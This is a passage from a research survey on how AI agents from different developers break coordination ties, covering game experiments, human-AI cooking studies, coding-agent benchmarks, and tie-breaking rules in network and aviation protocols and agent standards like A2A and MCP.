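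Resemblance can also give a signal meaning. *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who waves a red hat to ask for strawberries rather than blueberries. The paper turns this idea into a game called Hint-Guess, in which two players hold cards that each have a number and a letter, and both players see all the cards. One card in the guesser's hand is the target, but only the hinter knows which. The hinter shows one of its own cards, and the team wins if the guesser picks the target.

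Suppose the hinter has 1B and 3C, and the guesser has 1B and 2A. To indicate 2A, the hinter should show 3C, even though the two cards have nothing in common. The guesser can reason that the hinter would have shown 1B if the target were 1B.

For agents that learn the game from scratch, even a hint based on resemblance can have an arbitrary meaning. Ma and colleagues trained networks that could compare the cards' features, and these split into one group that hinted with similar cards and another that hinted with dissimilar ones. The networks played almost perfectly with partners from their own group and scored close to zero with partners from the other.

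Text agents from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all used similarity, presumably because they had learned it from human text. In cross-play with all kinds of hands, they did about as well as people, who win 75% of the time. In 48 games designed to require the kind of reasoning in the 3C example, they always gave the hint a person would give and always won. When the games also required them to compare partly similar cards, they won 92% of the time.

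Their mistakes were often less human. In one game, the hinter showed 1B, and the target was the guesser's own 1B. But the guesser, GPT-5.4, had devised a code that could distinguish more of the possible targets, and it followed that code and guessed 1A. Code agents generally did much worse because they sorted the cards and matched them by position instead of by resemblance.

A meaningful label can also conflict with the payoffs. In the Semantic Selection game, one lever pays slightly more, at 1.01, and another has a big red arrow pointing to it. Either lever would work if both agents chose it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-paying lever, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six of its programs.

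### A shared definition of a good plan

Since the models often recognised the safe plan but didn't choose it, developers might only need to agree on when to choose it. Hayler and colleagues propose a coordination-friendly definition, a short text that all developers would give their agents, containing general principles but no plan for any particular game. Under their handwritten version, agents reject any plan that relies on an arbitrary convention. To recognise such a convention, they ask whether a different, equivalent code could replace the one in the plan, and whether the players could swap roles.

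Text agents given the definition in Cat and Dog scored 5 every time. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played five games in every pairing, including with copies of themselves. Without the definition, they averaged 3.3. Examples of good play from three other games raised this average only to 4.3, and some pairs still lost points on average.

The researchers also tested copies of two models in nine games. The table shows how often coordination failed. In Cat and Dog, for example, failure means scoring 0 or less.

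| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | With definition | GPT-5.2 | With definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Repeated signalling | 4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Repeated signalling, unknown wiring | 8% | 4% | 14% | 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 21% | 3% | 20% | 13% |
| Large payoff table with several best cells | 34% | 3% | 22% | 16% |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
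| Narrow tunnel | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Repeated levers | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Failures became rarer in six games for Grok and five for GPT-5.2, although some of the differences are only two games in fifty. The definition didn't help in the three games where the players have to take different roles or find a common lever.

Scores sometimes fell even when there were fewer failures. In repeated signalling, Grok's copies had averaged 95.8 points and GPT-5.2's 82.7, because after a round or two they could tell what the signals meant. With the definition, both averaged exactly 50. They revealed the lever in every round and never formed a convention, even over ten rounds. Hayler and colleagues call this under-coordination and note that off-belief learning would have the same weakness, because it ignores what a partner's earlier signals have come to mean. They still consider under-coordination better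 than relying on an arbitrary code and failing badly.

Code agents benefited less. Scores for programs from different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46 in Cat and Dog, but fell from 9.53 to 7.10 in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where the definition discouraged a signaling convention that nearly all of them shared.

The researchers also had a language model search for a better definition by repeatedly editing candidates and testing them in two games. Under the winning definition, agents should prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. This definition improved Grok's play as a text agent more than the handwritten one did, and it brought modest gains when programs from different models played together. Neither definition raised text agents' scores in a small form of Hanabi.

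A developer's gain from adopting such a text alone depends on its agent's role. In Cat and Dog, Alice can secure 5 points by removing the wall if Bob guesses the animal he sees. If Bob alone follows the definition and Alice signals, he will quit and the team will earn 0.5 points.

In the tunnel and on the bridge, the definition rules out both "the left agent goes first" and "the right agent goes first" but offers no replacement. Grok's copies stopped destroying the bridge once they had the definition, but in 30% of games they took too long to cross, often because each was waiting for the other. Developers could add an instruction for agents to wait a random time, as GPT-5.2's program already did, when neither role has a better claim to going first.

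## Can AI agents break ties with people?

Developers could all give their agents the same definition of a good plan, but they can't make the people those agents meet use it. People bring their own habits and a culture that makes some options stand out. They also adjust quickly when a partner does something unexpected. Any of these can break a tie, so when a person and an agent coordinate, the agent may have contributed very little.

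### What people bring

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) uses Hanabi to measure how much people read into a partner's moves. For each card a player puts down, it calculates the probability that the play will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. If the card is equally likely to be any of eight possibilities and three of them would be successful plays, this probability is 5/8. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate.

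In 425 online games between people, players failed 26.2 percentage points less often than expected from the literal meaning of their hints. In simulated games between simple rule-based agents, the gap was −0.6 points. The online platform's community publishes its conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap. Arbitrary codes don't account for the whole gap, because a partner who only hints at cards that are ready to play also produces one.

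People still inferred more from hints than the hints literally said when their partner was an AI agent, but how well this worked depended on the agent. In an older set of 2,040 games, people played with one of three agents. They took similar risks with all three, playing cards that had an average 38% to 41% chance of failing based on literal information alone. These plays failed as little as 14.4% of the time with an agent that chose hints by reasoning about what the person would do next, compared with 34.4% with one that didn't.

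Some of what experienced players do is hard for a newcomer to guess. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compared people with agents trained by off-belief learning. People did better mainly because they used hints that point to a different card from the ones they touch, which none of the agents learned to use.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in an Overcooked kitchen and found that the people followed several conventions. A developer may therefore find no single human convention to copy. Only one of the agents, which was trained on a range of conventions, beat the average score of people playing with an expert human partner.

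### Agents that wait for the person to give way

That kitchen, the Coordination Ring, has a clear tie. The players carry ingredients around a central counter and can both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise. If they go in opposite directions, they block each other.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied this kitchen and four others. They trained one agent by self-play, another in a population of agents that practised together, and a third with a program that learned to imitate people from recordings of human pairs. They then recruited 60 people online and gave each one type of agent as a partner. The agent trained with the imitator scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two.

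In the ring, the agents trained without human data usually expected one particular direction for each part of the task. People had no such preference, so the person and the agent often collided, and kept colliding until the person gave way. The third agent could lead or follow. It kept to its own route when taking a plate to the pot, but tended to adopt the person's route when carrying onions. Carroll and colleagues present these as informal observations.

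The third agent's advantage was smaller with real people than with a simulated person. Carroll and colleagues suspect that real people learned to work around the self-play agents, which the simulated person could not do. In a cramped kitchen, for example, a self-play agent always delivered soup by the same route, even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to keep that route clear. An agent that never adapts can therefore score fairly well when its partner adapts to it.

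### Practising with many partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to make the agent do the adapting. Their method, fictitious co-play, works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, so that some may learn to go clockwise and others anticlockwise.
2. Save three versions of each agent: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. This gives 96 partners of varying skill.
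3. Train a new agent with all 96. Their behaviour stays fixed, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

The researchers tested the method with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games in five kitchens with changing partners. After every two games, they said which of the two partners they preferred. Participants delivered significantly more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a population or with a model that imitated people. They also preferred it to all three, though the preference over the agent trained with the imitating model was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). One participant wrote that some partners moved around them, while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

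The fictitious co-play agent also handled a second tie better than the other agents. Some kitchens have two identical cooking pots, which people used about equally. So did this agent, while the others strongly favoured one pot.

However, experience with different ways of breaking ties explains only part of the improvement. When Strouse and colleagues left out the untrained and half-trained partners, the agent still practised with 32 fully trained partners that could break ties differently, but its average deliveries with a program that imitated people fell from 10.6 to 4.7. It also did much worse with real people. Real people stood still for much of each game, which a fully trained partner rarely does. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning to work with slow or unskilled partners.

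People can also want different things, and practice with many tie-breaking partners does not prepare an agent for that. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. A fictitious co-play agent added onions to the tomato soups, which made them worthless.

### Practising in many kitchens

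*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) varies the kitchen instead of the partner. The agent practises only with a copy of itself, but a program keeps generating new layouts. A habit such as "always use the pot on the left" is of little use when the pots are in different places in each layout, so the agent has to learn something more general.

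The researchers first tried this on a small diverging task, in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and must go to different green squares. Agents trained by ordinary self-play did poorly with partners from other training runs. Agents that had practised with random starting points and targets scored 0.931 on a layout they had never seen. An agent that always adapted to its partner's choice would score 0.955. The score fell to 0.404 when the researchers added a second pair of target squares, which doubled the number of equally good plans. Agents without a memory of earlier steps failed to learn the task, which suggests that the agents break the tie by watching which way their partner starts to move.

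The researchers then recruited 80 people, 40 for the Coordination Ring and 40 for the Counter Circuit, a larger kitchen where players can also pass onions over a counter. Each person played with several agents in random order and rated them on seven scales. Although the new agent had not trained in either kitchen, people scored significantly higher with it than with a fictitious co-play agent that had. They scored highest with E3T, which trains an agent with a partly random partner and teaches it to predict the partner's moves.

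People nevertheless rated the new agent above E3T. They found it the most adaptive and the least frustrating, and a version with extra practice in the test kitchen got significantly higher ratings than E3T. The new agent also collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues think it gets out of people's way even when this loses points, and that following a person's lead lowers the score if the person's plan is poor.

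This willingness to yield didn't make the agents get stuck when paired with each other. In the five standard kitchens, agents from separate training runs scored higher together than agents trained by any of the other methods. But these separately trained agents all came from the same training program, unlike robots from two different companies.

### Do models and people find the same things obvious?

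In a kitchen, an agent can watch where the person is going. When a person and a language model must each name an option without seeing the other's choice, they can match reliably only if the same option stands out to both. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* tested more than 20 models on two sets of 14 multiple-choice questions. About 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered these questions for a study published in 2010. The instructions were to pick any option, guess what a partner would pick, or coordinate with the partner.

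The main results combine seven models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI, which answered each question 90 times with the options in different orders. The score is the agreement rate multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores 1. When people had to coordinate, they scored 1.85 on the Amsterdam questions and 2.18 on the Nottingham ones. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Some of this shortfall may come from mixing developers. In an appendix table, Meta's models score 2.50 on their own on the Nottingham questions and Alibaba's score 2.14, although the accompanying discussion still describes people as better than each family.

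Three of the Nottingham questions show how the answers differed when the players had to coordinate:

| Options | Most common choice among people | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Split between two answers |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Usually the first option listed |
| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy | Money | Most often chocolate |

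The researchers had GPT-5.2 sort the answers by what made them stand out, such as being unique, extreme or central. In Nottingham, people's choices reflected most of these features, but the choices of OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B clustered on central options. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* calls this a centrality bias.

More reasoning didn't help. At a higher reasoning setting, GPT-oss-120B often wrote a longer argument and then chose the first option on a randomly shuffled list. Models could also find patterns few people would notice. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people most often expected a partner to choose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

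Asking for the culturally relevant option worked much better. The new prompt told the models that they and their partner were from Nottingham and asked what people there would choose. On the question about days, two answers agreed about 95% of the time, nearly always on Saturday night. Overall, the models matched or outperformed people in both cities. But GPT-oss-120B sometimes relied too heavily on the local cue and chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league. The original prompt had described the partner as another language model, so telling the models that they were playing with a person may explain part of the improvement.

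### Agreeing with each other but not with people

These scores measure how often models agree with other models and people with other people, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would agree with a person. When the researchers asked for the option most different from the rest, the models usually chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. They now agreed with each other almost as often as people did (2.86 against 2.88). But people agreed on Florida, so a model and a person would usually have failed to agree.

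An appendix reports a more direct test that mixed people's answers with GPT-oss-120B's. When the instruction was to coordinate, adding the model's answers lowered the score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. With the cultural prompt, the score still fell, by 0.09 and 0.49 respectively.

The Nottingham result is worse than it looks. If half the answers come from people and half from the model, then a quarter of the possible pairs combine two people, a quarter combine two of the model's answers, and half combine a person with the model. The mixed group scored 2.18 − 0.87 = 1.31. Even if the model agreed with itself no more often than chance, the score for a person paired with the model would be only

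(4 × 1.31 − 2.18 − 1) / 2 = 1.03,

about the same as for random choice. If the model agreed with itself more often than that, as seems likely, its score with people was lower still. In Ballestero and colleagues' test, too, models matched each other more often than people did, which doesn't mean that they would match people.

### Dividing disks with recorded partners

The same researchers tested models on the Bargaining Table, a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players have positions on a 9 × 9 board with several disks, each worth points. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to one of the two players. If both assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its points. If they disagree, both lose 20% of the disk's value.

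The human choices came from 93 students in an earlier experiment, so the students couldn't react to the model. Over ten games, the students' choices earned a combined 51.5 points when paired with each other. Replacing one player with GPT-oss-120B raised this to about 61 points, whichever side the model played. The smaller GPT-oss-20B lowered it to about 47, and more reasoning again made no clear difference.

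A simple rule that assigns each disk to the nearest player did better than either model, earning 66 points in one position and 76 in the other. Distance doesn't affect a disk's value, but both players can see it, so it gives them a focal point. The larger model behaved much like this cooperative rule, which suggests that it did well by using the same visible cue as the students.

Recorded choices are less of a problem here than they would be in Overcooked, because the players choose only once and never see each other's moves. But people might choose differently if they knew their partner was a language model. They might expect it to be greedier than a student, for example, and concede more disks.

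### Who broke the tie?

These results don't show that an agent and a person can break a tie without a convention. In the ring, the person may have given way. On the question about days, the models succeeded by using a habit that people already share, as they did in Hint-Guess, where models and people both read hints by resemblance. Hu and colleagues' other-play agent did better with human Hanabi players than a self-play agent did, but those players could also adjust to it during the game.

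A team can score well even when an agent contributes little. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod et al., 2025) measured how often one player's action let the other do something useful, such as when one cook puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up. This was rare in teams that paired people with state-of-the-art Overcooked agents, even when the teams scored well. But this measure can't show who gave way in the ring, because two cooks can agree on a direction without handing each other anything.

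*NestRL* (2026) points out that if the agent and the person both adapt, they may never settle on a joint plan. They could keep switching sides like the two corridor robots, although a person is more likely to notice and stop.

An experiment in the ring kitchen could separate these explanations:

- The experimenters would record which way each player goes before either has seen the other move. If pairs choose the same direction more than half the time, they probably share a cue.
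- They would show half of the people a mirror image of the kitchen, in which clockwise looks like anticlockwise. Suppose both the person and the agent choose what looks like clockwise with probability 0.8. They will go the same way 68% of the time with the normal picture, but only 32% of the time with the mirrored one. If they share no such preference, both rates will be close to 50%.
- They would pair some people with an agent that never changes direction, and some agents with a person who has instructions never to change. How quickly each pair stops colliding would show how well the person and the agent adapt on their own.
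- In the remaining pairs, both players would be free to change, and the experimenters would record who turned round first after a collision.

Developers would need such results to predict how well their agents will work with another company's. A robot that always goes clockwise and one that always goes anticlockwise may each work well with people, who learn to give way, but not with each other. Human habits would help if both robots had learned the same one, such as keeping to the right in a city where pedestrians do. In the ring kitchen, where people have no preferred direction, copying them would not break the tie between the robots.

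## Do messages and common protocols remove the tie?

Most software agents can exchange messages, but their proposals can conflict just as their actions can. Two robots that keep blocking each other in a kitchen could agree on a direction if they were able to talk, but they could also propose conflicting directions.

### Two agents and one file

Suppose that company A's coding agent and company B's coding agent both need to change the same file. Either can go first, as long as the other waits and then builds on the new version. If A's agent writes "I'll edit the file first" and B's agent reads this before making a plan of its own, B's agent can agree and the tie is gone. The exchange goes wrong when the messages cross:

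1. Both agents announce at the same moment that they will edit first.
2. Each reads a claim that conflicts with its own. Both are accommodating, so each offers to wait.
3. Each reads that the other has given way. Both start editing, and their changes conflict.

Two stubborn agents would get stuck at the first step, and two very polite ones at the second. Angluin's argument implies that sending more messages won't break the tie as long as the messages keep crossing and both agents respond to them in the same way.

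How often messages cross depends on how quickly the agents read them. Suppose each agent sends its claim at a random moment within the same minute. If each agent reads the other's claim two seconds after it is sent, the claims cross about 7% of the time. But many language-model agents read new messages only between steps of their work. With a 20-second delay, the claims cross about 56% of the time.

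Messages can also get lost. In the "two generals" problem, no fixed number of messages over an unreliable channel can make both sides certain of a joint plan. Suppose there were a shortest exchange that always worked. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so it must act the same way whether or not it did. The receiver must then also act correctly without the message, so a shorter exchange would have been enough. Developers usually handle this by making one kind of failure harmless. If A's agent edits only after B's agent has promised to wait, a lost promise leaves both of them waiting, but they never edit at the same time.

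### Whoever speaks first sets the terms

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models coordinate when they can talk freely. Two agents each received a copy of the same 6 × 6 maze with about half the squares hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents took turns writing messages and had to agree on every move. The researchers prescribed no format apart from a closing phrase. The score is the share of the distance to the goal that the agreed route covers, so 1 means the agents reached the goal.

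The researchers first paired 32 models with their own copies. Nearly all did worse than when a single agent had both halves of the map. One pair of Grok 3 agents failed because of a tie between two ways of writing coordinates. The first agent used (1, 2) to mean row 1, column 2, and the second read it as column 1, row 2. The start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5) look the same in both systems, so nothing revealed the mismatch. The first agent then accepted that an open square on its own map was a wall.

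OpenAI's o3 avoided this problem by explaining its coordinates in its first message. When o3 wrote only the opening message and two weaker agents continued without it, they played substantially better, even though o3 had seen only half the maze and couldn't have given them the route. The model helped less when it joined later. When it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style.

The same effect appeared between developers. Each row of this table shows a pair of models from different companies, with the one that did better with its own copies named first:

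| Pair | First model starts | Second model starts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Grok 3 Mini and GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Grok 3 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

All six pairs scored higher when the better collaborator started, by 0.11 on average. The margins of error are between 0.06 and 0.09, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The models are also old, and newer ones may explain their notation more reliably.

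Speaking order can settle a tie between notations because the second agent tends to adopt the notation the first one uses. In this experiment, though, the researchers decided who spoke first. If agents from two companies both open the conversation, they may start with different notations and have no rule for choosing between them.

### Coding agents with and without messages

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let pairs of agents message each other at any time. The 652 tasks come from 12 open-source software libraries. Each agent adds one feature to its own copy of the code without seeing its partner's copy, and the two features usually require changes in the same places. A program then merges the copies and tests both features. Both agents in a pair always ran the same model.

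Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about a quarter of the tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features. Messaging made no difference to the success rate. Averaged over five models, pairs succeeded 17.6% of the time without messages and 17.1% with them, although some pairs spent as much as a fifth of their steps communicating.

Messages helped most of the models avoid conflicting edits. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the two sets of changes conflicted 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Some of this difference may arise because agents planned early more often when a task was easy to divide, but it also appeared in seven of eight groups of tasks sorted by difficulty. Pairs that avoided conflicts also named exact line numbers more often.

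This suggests that the agents could agree on who would edit which lines, the part of the job most like a tie, but still failed at the rest. In one task, two agents exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, about where each would edit a function. One of them reported the wrong default value for a new setting, and neither noticed. That setting had a correct value, so the error wasn't a failure to break a tie. The overall success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the agents break ties.

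Some failures did resemble the dispute over the file. One agent warned its partner not to add a block of code because then both would add it. The partner added it anyway, and its faulty version survived the merge. Another agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures and attributed 42% of them to agents that knew their partner's plans but acted as if they didn't.

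Successful pairs sometimes negotiated by having one agent list options, each stating what both agents would do, and letting the other choose. This works well for a tie because only one agent makes the final choice. It fails if both agents send a list and each waits for the other to pick.

### Networks where everyone talks at once

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) connected 4, 8 or 16 copies of one model in a network where each agent could write only to its neighbours. Messages crossed by design, because all the agents wrote at the same time and read their neighbours' messages in the next round. Every agent had a unique first name. After a fixed number of rounds, each gave its final answer, and the network succeeded only if all the answers were compatible.

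Three of the tasks are close to the ties in earlier sections. In the consensus task, all the agents must choose the same value, 0 or 1. In leader election, exactly one must say that it is the leader. In colouring, each agent joins a group, and no two neighbours may be in the same one. The success rates for five of the ten models were:

| Model | Consensus | Leader election | Colouring |
|---|---|---|---|
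| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 89% | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 96% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99% | 86% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 19% | 14% |

Unique names make leader election much easier, because copies of one model can all apply the same rule, such as "the first name in alphabetical order". But agents from several developers might choose different rules.

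Colouring is harder, although there are always enough groups. The number of groups is one more than the largest number of neighbours any agent has, so an agent that chooses after all its neighbours can always find a free group. The agents could therefore choose one at a time in any order, but they have to agree on that order. In one game, several agents saw that too many of them had picked group 2, so they moved to group 3 and conflicted again. Two of them then complained to each other that their messages had crossed.

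In another game, an agent named Henry tried to set a turn order with random numbers. Henry sent "PRIORITY: 42" to its neighbours and asked for their numbers, without explaining how it would use them. Five neighbours guessed the purpose and replied with 1, 7, 17, 17 and 43, while a sixth didn't take part. The two 17s created a new tie, which a much larger range of random numbers would almost certainly have prevented. Some agents also chose groups without waiting for their turn.

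Agents can also give way to each other for too long. In a task where neighbours had to form pairs, Kyle and Dorothy each told the other that it was about to pair with someone else. Both plans fell through, but neither agent wrote again, because each remembered the other as taken. They ended the game without partners, although they could have paired with each other. An agent that gives way should say for how long, so both know when the offer is open again.

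### How rival makers already break ties

Internet engineers and aircraft manufacturers have had to solve these problems for machines from different companies. Their standards specify in advance what each machine must do when two of them make the same claim, rather than relying on the machines to agree.

When two devices set up a video call, several network paths between them may work. Interactive Connectivity Establishment (ICE) is a standard procedure for finding one. One device takes the "controlling" role and makes the final choice. Normally this is the device that started the process, which *RFC 8839*, an Internet Engineering Task Force standard, defines as the one that makes the offer to connect. But when a third party arranges the call, both devices may take the same role.

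Keranen (2018), in *RFC 8445*, sets out how they resolve this. Every test message contains the sender's role and a random 64-bit number. When a controlling device receives a message from another device that also claims control, it does the following:

1. It compares the two numbers. If its own is smaller, it gives up control.
2. If its own is larger or equal, it keeps control and replies with an error code. The other device then gives up the control it had claimed.

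The device with the larger number ends up in control, whichever message arrives first. If messages cross, the device with the smaller number may learn twice that it should give up control, but it doesn't switch back because the error refers to the role in its earlier message. The two coding agents lacked such a rule and kept reversing their positions. If the ICE numbers are equal, both devices give up control and draw new numbers, and the device with the larger new number takes control.

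ICE devices therefore share the message format and the rule that the larger number wins, and chance decides only which device wins. Like the random-bit ordering of Patil and colleagues, the method would fail if one maker let the smaller number win.

**Internet routers.** Networks that belong to different companies exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Two routers may open connections to each other at the same time when they need only one. Under the 2006 BGP standard, RFC 4271, they keep the connection opened by the router with the higher numerical identifier. The standard uses the opposite order when a router has several otherwise equal routes, and the router prefers the one from the neighbour with the lowest identifier. Either order would have worked in both cases, as long as every maker used the same one. The routers know both identifiers and apply the same rule, which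 involves no randomness, so they always keep the same router's connection.

The aircraft collision avoidance system TCAS tells one pilot to climb and the other to descend. When one aircraft's unit chooses a direction, it sends that choice to the other unit, which chooses the opposite. If both happen to choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher address reverses its choice, which avoids a second attempt that might come too late. The address is a 24-bit number that a national authority assigns to each aircraft. Units from different makers follow the same published rules.

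In early Ethernet networks, many computers shared one cable, and two that transmitted at once garbled each other's data. After a first collision, each computer waits for 0 or 1 time slots, chosen at random. After a second, it chooses from 0 to 3, after a third from 0 to 7, and so on up to a limit. Two computers collide again with probability 1/2 on the first retry, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and 1/16 on the fourth. The chance that they are still tied after four retries is therefore 1 in 1,024, the same as after ten rounds of coin tosses at the narrow tunnel. The computers must share the slot length and the range of waiting times, but they don't need identifiers or a winner agreed in advance. Modern Ethernet gives each computer its own link, so these collisions no longer occur, but Wi-Fi still uses random waits.

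### What the agent protocols leave open

The two best-known standards for AI agents are Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in 2025, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool, while A2A standardises how one agent delegates work to another. More than 150 organisations support A2A.

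A2A gives agents several of the things they need to break ties:

- **Identity.** Each agent publishes a card that states who it is, what it can do and how to reach it. But the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both protocols, cautions that an unsigned card is only "a suggestion". An agent could claim a false name.
- **Roles within a task.** One agent asks for the work and the other does it, or rejects it. The server that receives the request gives the task a unique identifier and reports its status.
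- **An order for connection methods.** An agent may offer several equally good ways to connect. It lists them by preference, and the other agent uses the first one it supports. This is a complete tie-breaking rule, because both sides know whose list counts.

A2A's core objects include no comparable rule for the work itself. Google Cloud's description of an A2A task has fields for its identifier, context, status, results, history and metadata, but none for a lock or a priority. Suppose A's agent and B's agent each ask a third company's agent to change the same file. Their requests create two tasks with different identifiers, and each may be unable to see the other's task, because an A2A agent can list only the tasks it has permission to see. The third agent has to notice the conflict and decide which request to carry out first. If A's and B's agents instead ask each other to do the job, both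 tasks are valid, and A2A has no rule for choosing between them.

MCP leaves such decisions to whoever runs the tool. The July 2026 version removed sessions from the core protocol. A server that needs to remember something between requests now creates its own reference for it, which the agent sends back each time (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The developer of a file server could use such a reference as a lock, so that only the agent that holds it may edit the file, but another file server might have no lock or use one that works differently. The new version recommends, but doesn't require, that agents identify themselves with every request. *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also makes support for long-running tasks an optional extension.

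Both protocols therefore help agents exchange requests, but they leave much of coordination unspecified, such as which agent has authority to decide and when the agents synchronise. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) includes both in a full description of coordination. Developers could add a tie-breaking rule without replacing either protocol. In A2A, for example, the metadata could carry a random number, and an agreed extension could state that the agent with the larger number goes first. The corresponding rule in ICE takes less than a page.

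Davidson and colleagues doubt that fixed protocols can solve the wider problem. They argue that nobody can write a protocol for every situation in advance or force other companies' agents to follow it. The first point is a good reason to teach agents to explain their notation and plans. But a tie-breaking rule doesn't need to describe every situation, because "the larger number goes first" works equally well for files, tunnels and delivery bays once the agents recognise the tie. Enforcement also matters less in a true tie. By Lewis's definition of a convention, each party wants to follow it if the others do, so a company that ignored the rule would mainly cause its own agents to fail.

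### Four ways to choose

The approaches differ in what the developers must share and in who or what makes the choice:

| Approach | What developers must share | What breaks the tie | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random retry | A way to notice a clash | Chance, after a failed attempt | Lost time |
| Identifiers and an order | Unique identifiers and the same direction of comparison | The higher or lower identifier | One side may always win |
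| A platform that assigns roles | Access to the platform | The platform, often by order of arrival | Dependence on the platform |
| Written principles | A text that agents interpret in the same way | Each agent's own reasoning | Agents may recognise a tie and still not break it |

Random retry requires the least cooperation from the other company. If B's agent always tries again after exactly 20 seconds, A's agent can still avoid retrying at the same time by varying its own wait. An order based on identifiers is faster, but both companies have to adopt the same one. A platform can settle ties between agents that have no information about each other's rules, provided they all follow its decisions.

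Written principles are the most flexible, and agents can apply them without communicating. The coordination-friendly definition that Hayler and colleagues tested made language models avoid arbitrary codes, but it didn't specify which of them should cross the bridge first. In *CooperBench*, Khatua and colleagues told their agents to share exact line numbers early and divide each file between them, and revised these instructions repeatedly, but saw only marginal improvements. Principles seem most useful for helping agents recognise a tie, which they can then break with a specific rule.

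In ICE, if one device has the full version of the software and the other a simpler one, the one with the full version takes control. If both have the full version, the device that started the process takes control. They compare random numbers only if they still end up in the same role. Agents from different developers could likewise start with any relevant difference that both can see and use chance only when there is none.

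### Keeping the order fair

A fixed order can favour one company. If agents go in alphabetical order, a developer can name its agent "Aardvark" and always go first. Even if nobody cheats, the order may create a role convention like the one in the narrow tunnel, where one company's vehicles always got the better role.

Which agent wins the tie hardly matters when neither role is better. Two routers need only one connection, and it makes little difference which one opens it. A pilot gains nothing by climbing instead of descending. National authorities also assign the aircraft addresses, so manufacturers can't choose low ones. When going first is valuable, as it may be for two delivery vehicles, drawing new random numbers at each meeting gives each side an equal chance.

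But a dishonest agent could always send the largest possible number. The computer scientist Manuel Blum showed in 1981 how two people who distrust each other can toss a fair coin by telephone, and agents can use the same idea:

1. Each agent draws a random number and combines it with its own identifier. It sends a cryptographic fingerprint of the result, which hides the number but lets the other agent check it later.
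2. When both fingerprints have arrived, the agents reveal their numbers and check them.
3. They add the two numbers. If the sum is even, the agent with the lower identifier goes first. If it is odd, the other agent does.

Neither agent can change its number after seeing the other's. The sum is equally likely to be even or odd if at least one agent draws its number at random, so a low identifier gives no advantage. Including the identifiers in the fingerprints prevents an agent from copying its partner's fingerprint and number, which would make the sum even every time. An agent that sees it has lost could refuse to reveal its number, so the rule should treat a refusal as giving way.

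### Platforms that fail, and time lost to chance

A platform that assigns roles can fail, leaving every agent that depends on it stuck. Operators reduce this risk by running several copies of its server, but then the copies have to break a tie over which one leads. Raft, a widely used method for keeping such servers consistent, does this with random waiting times. The server whose wait ends first asks the others for their votes, usually before any rival does. Operators can also make locks expire so that a crashed agent doesn't block a file forever.

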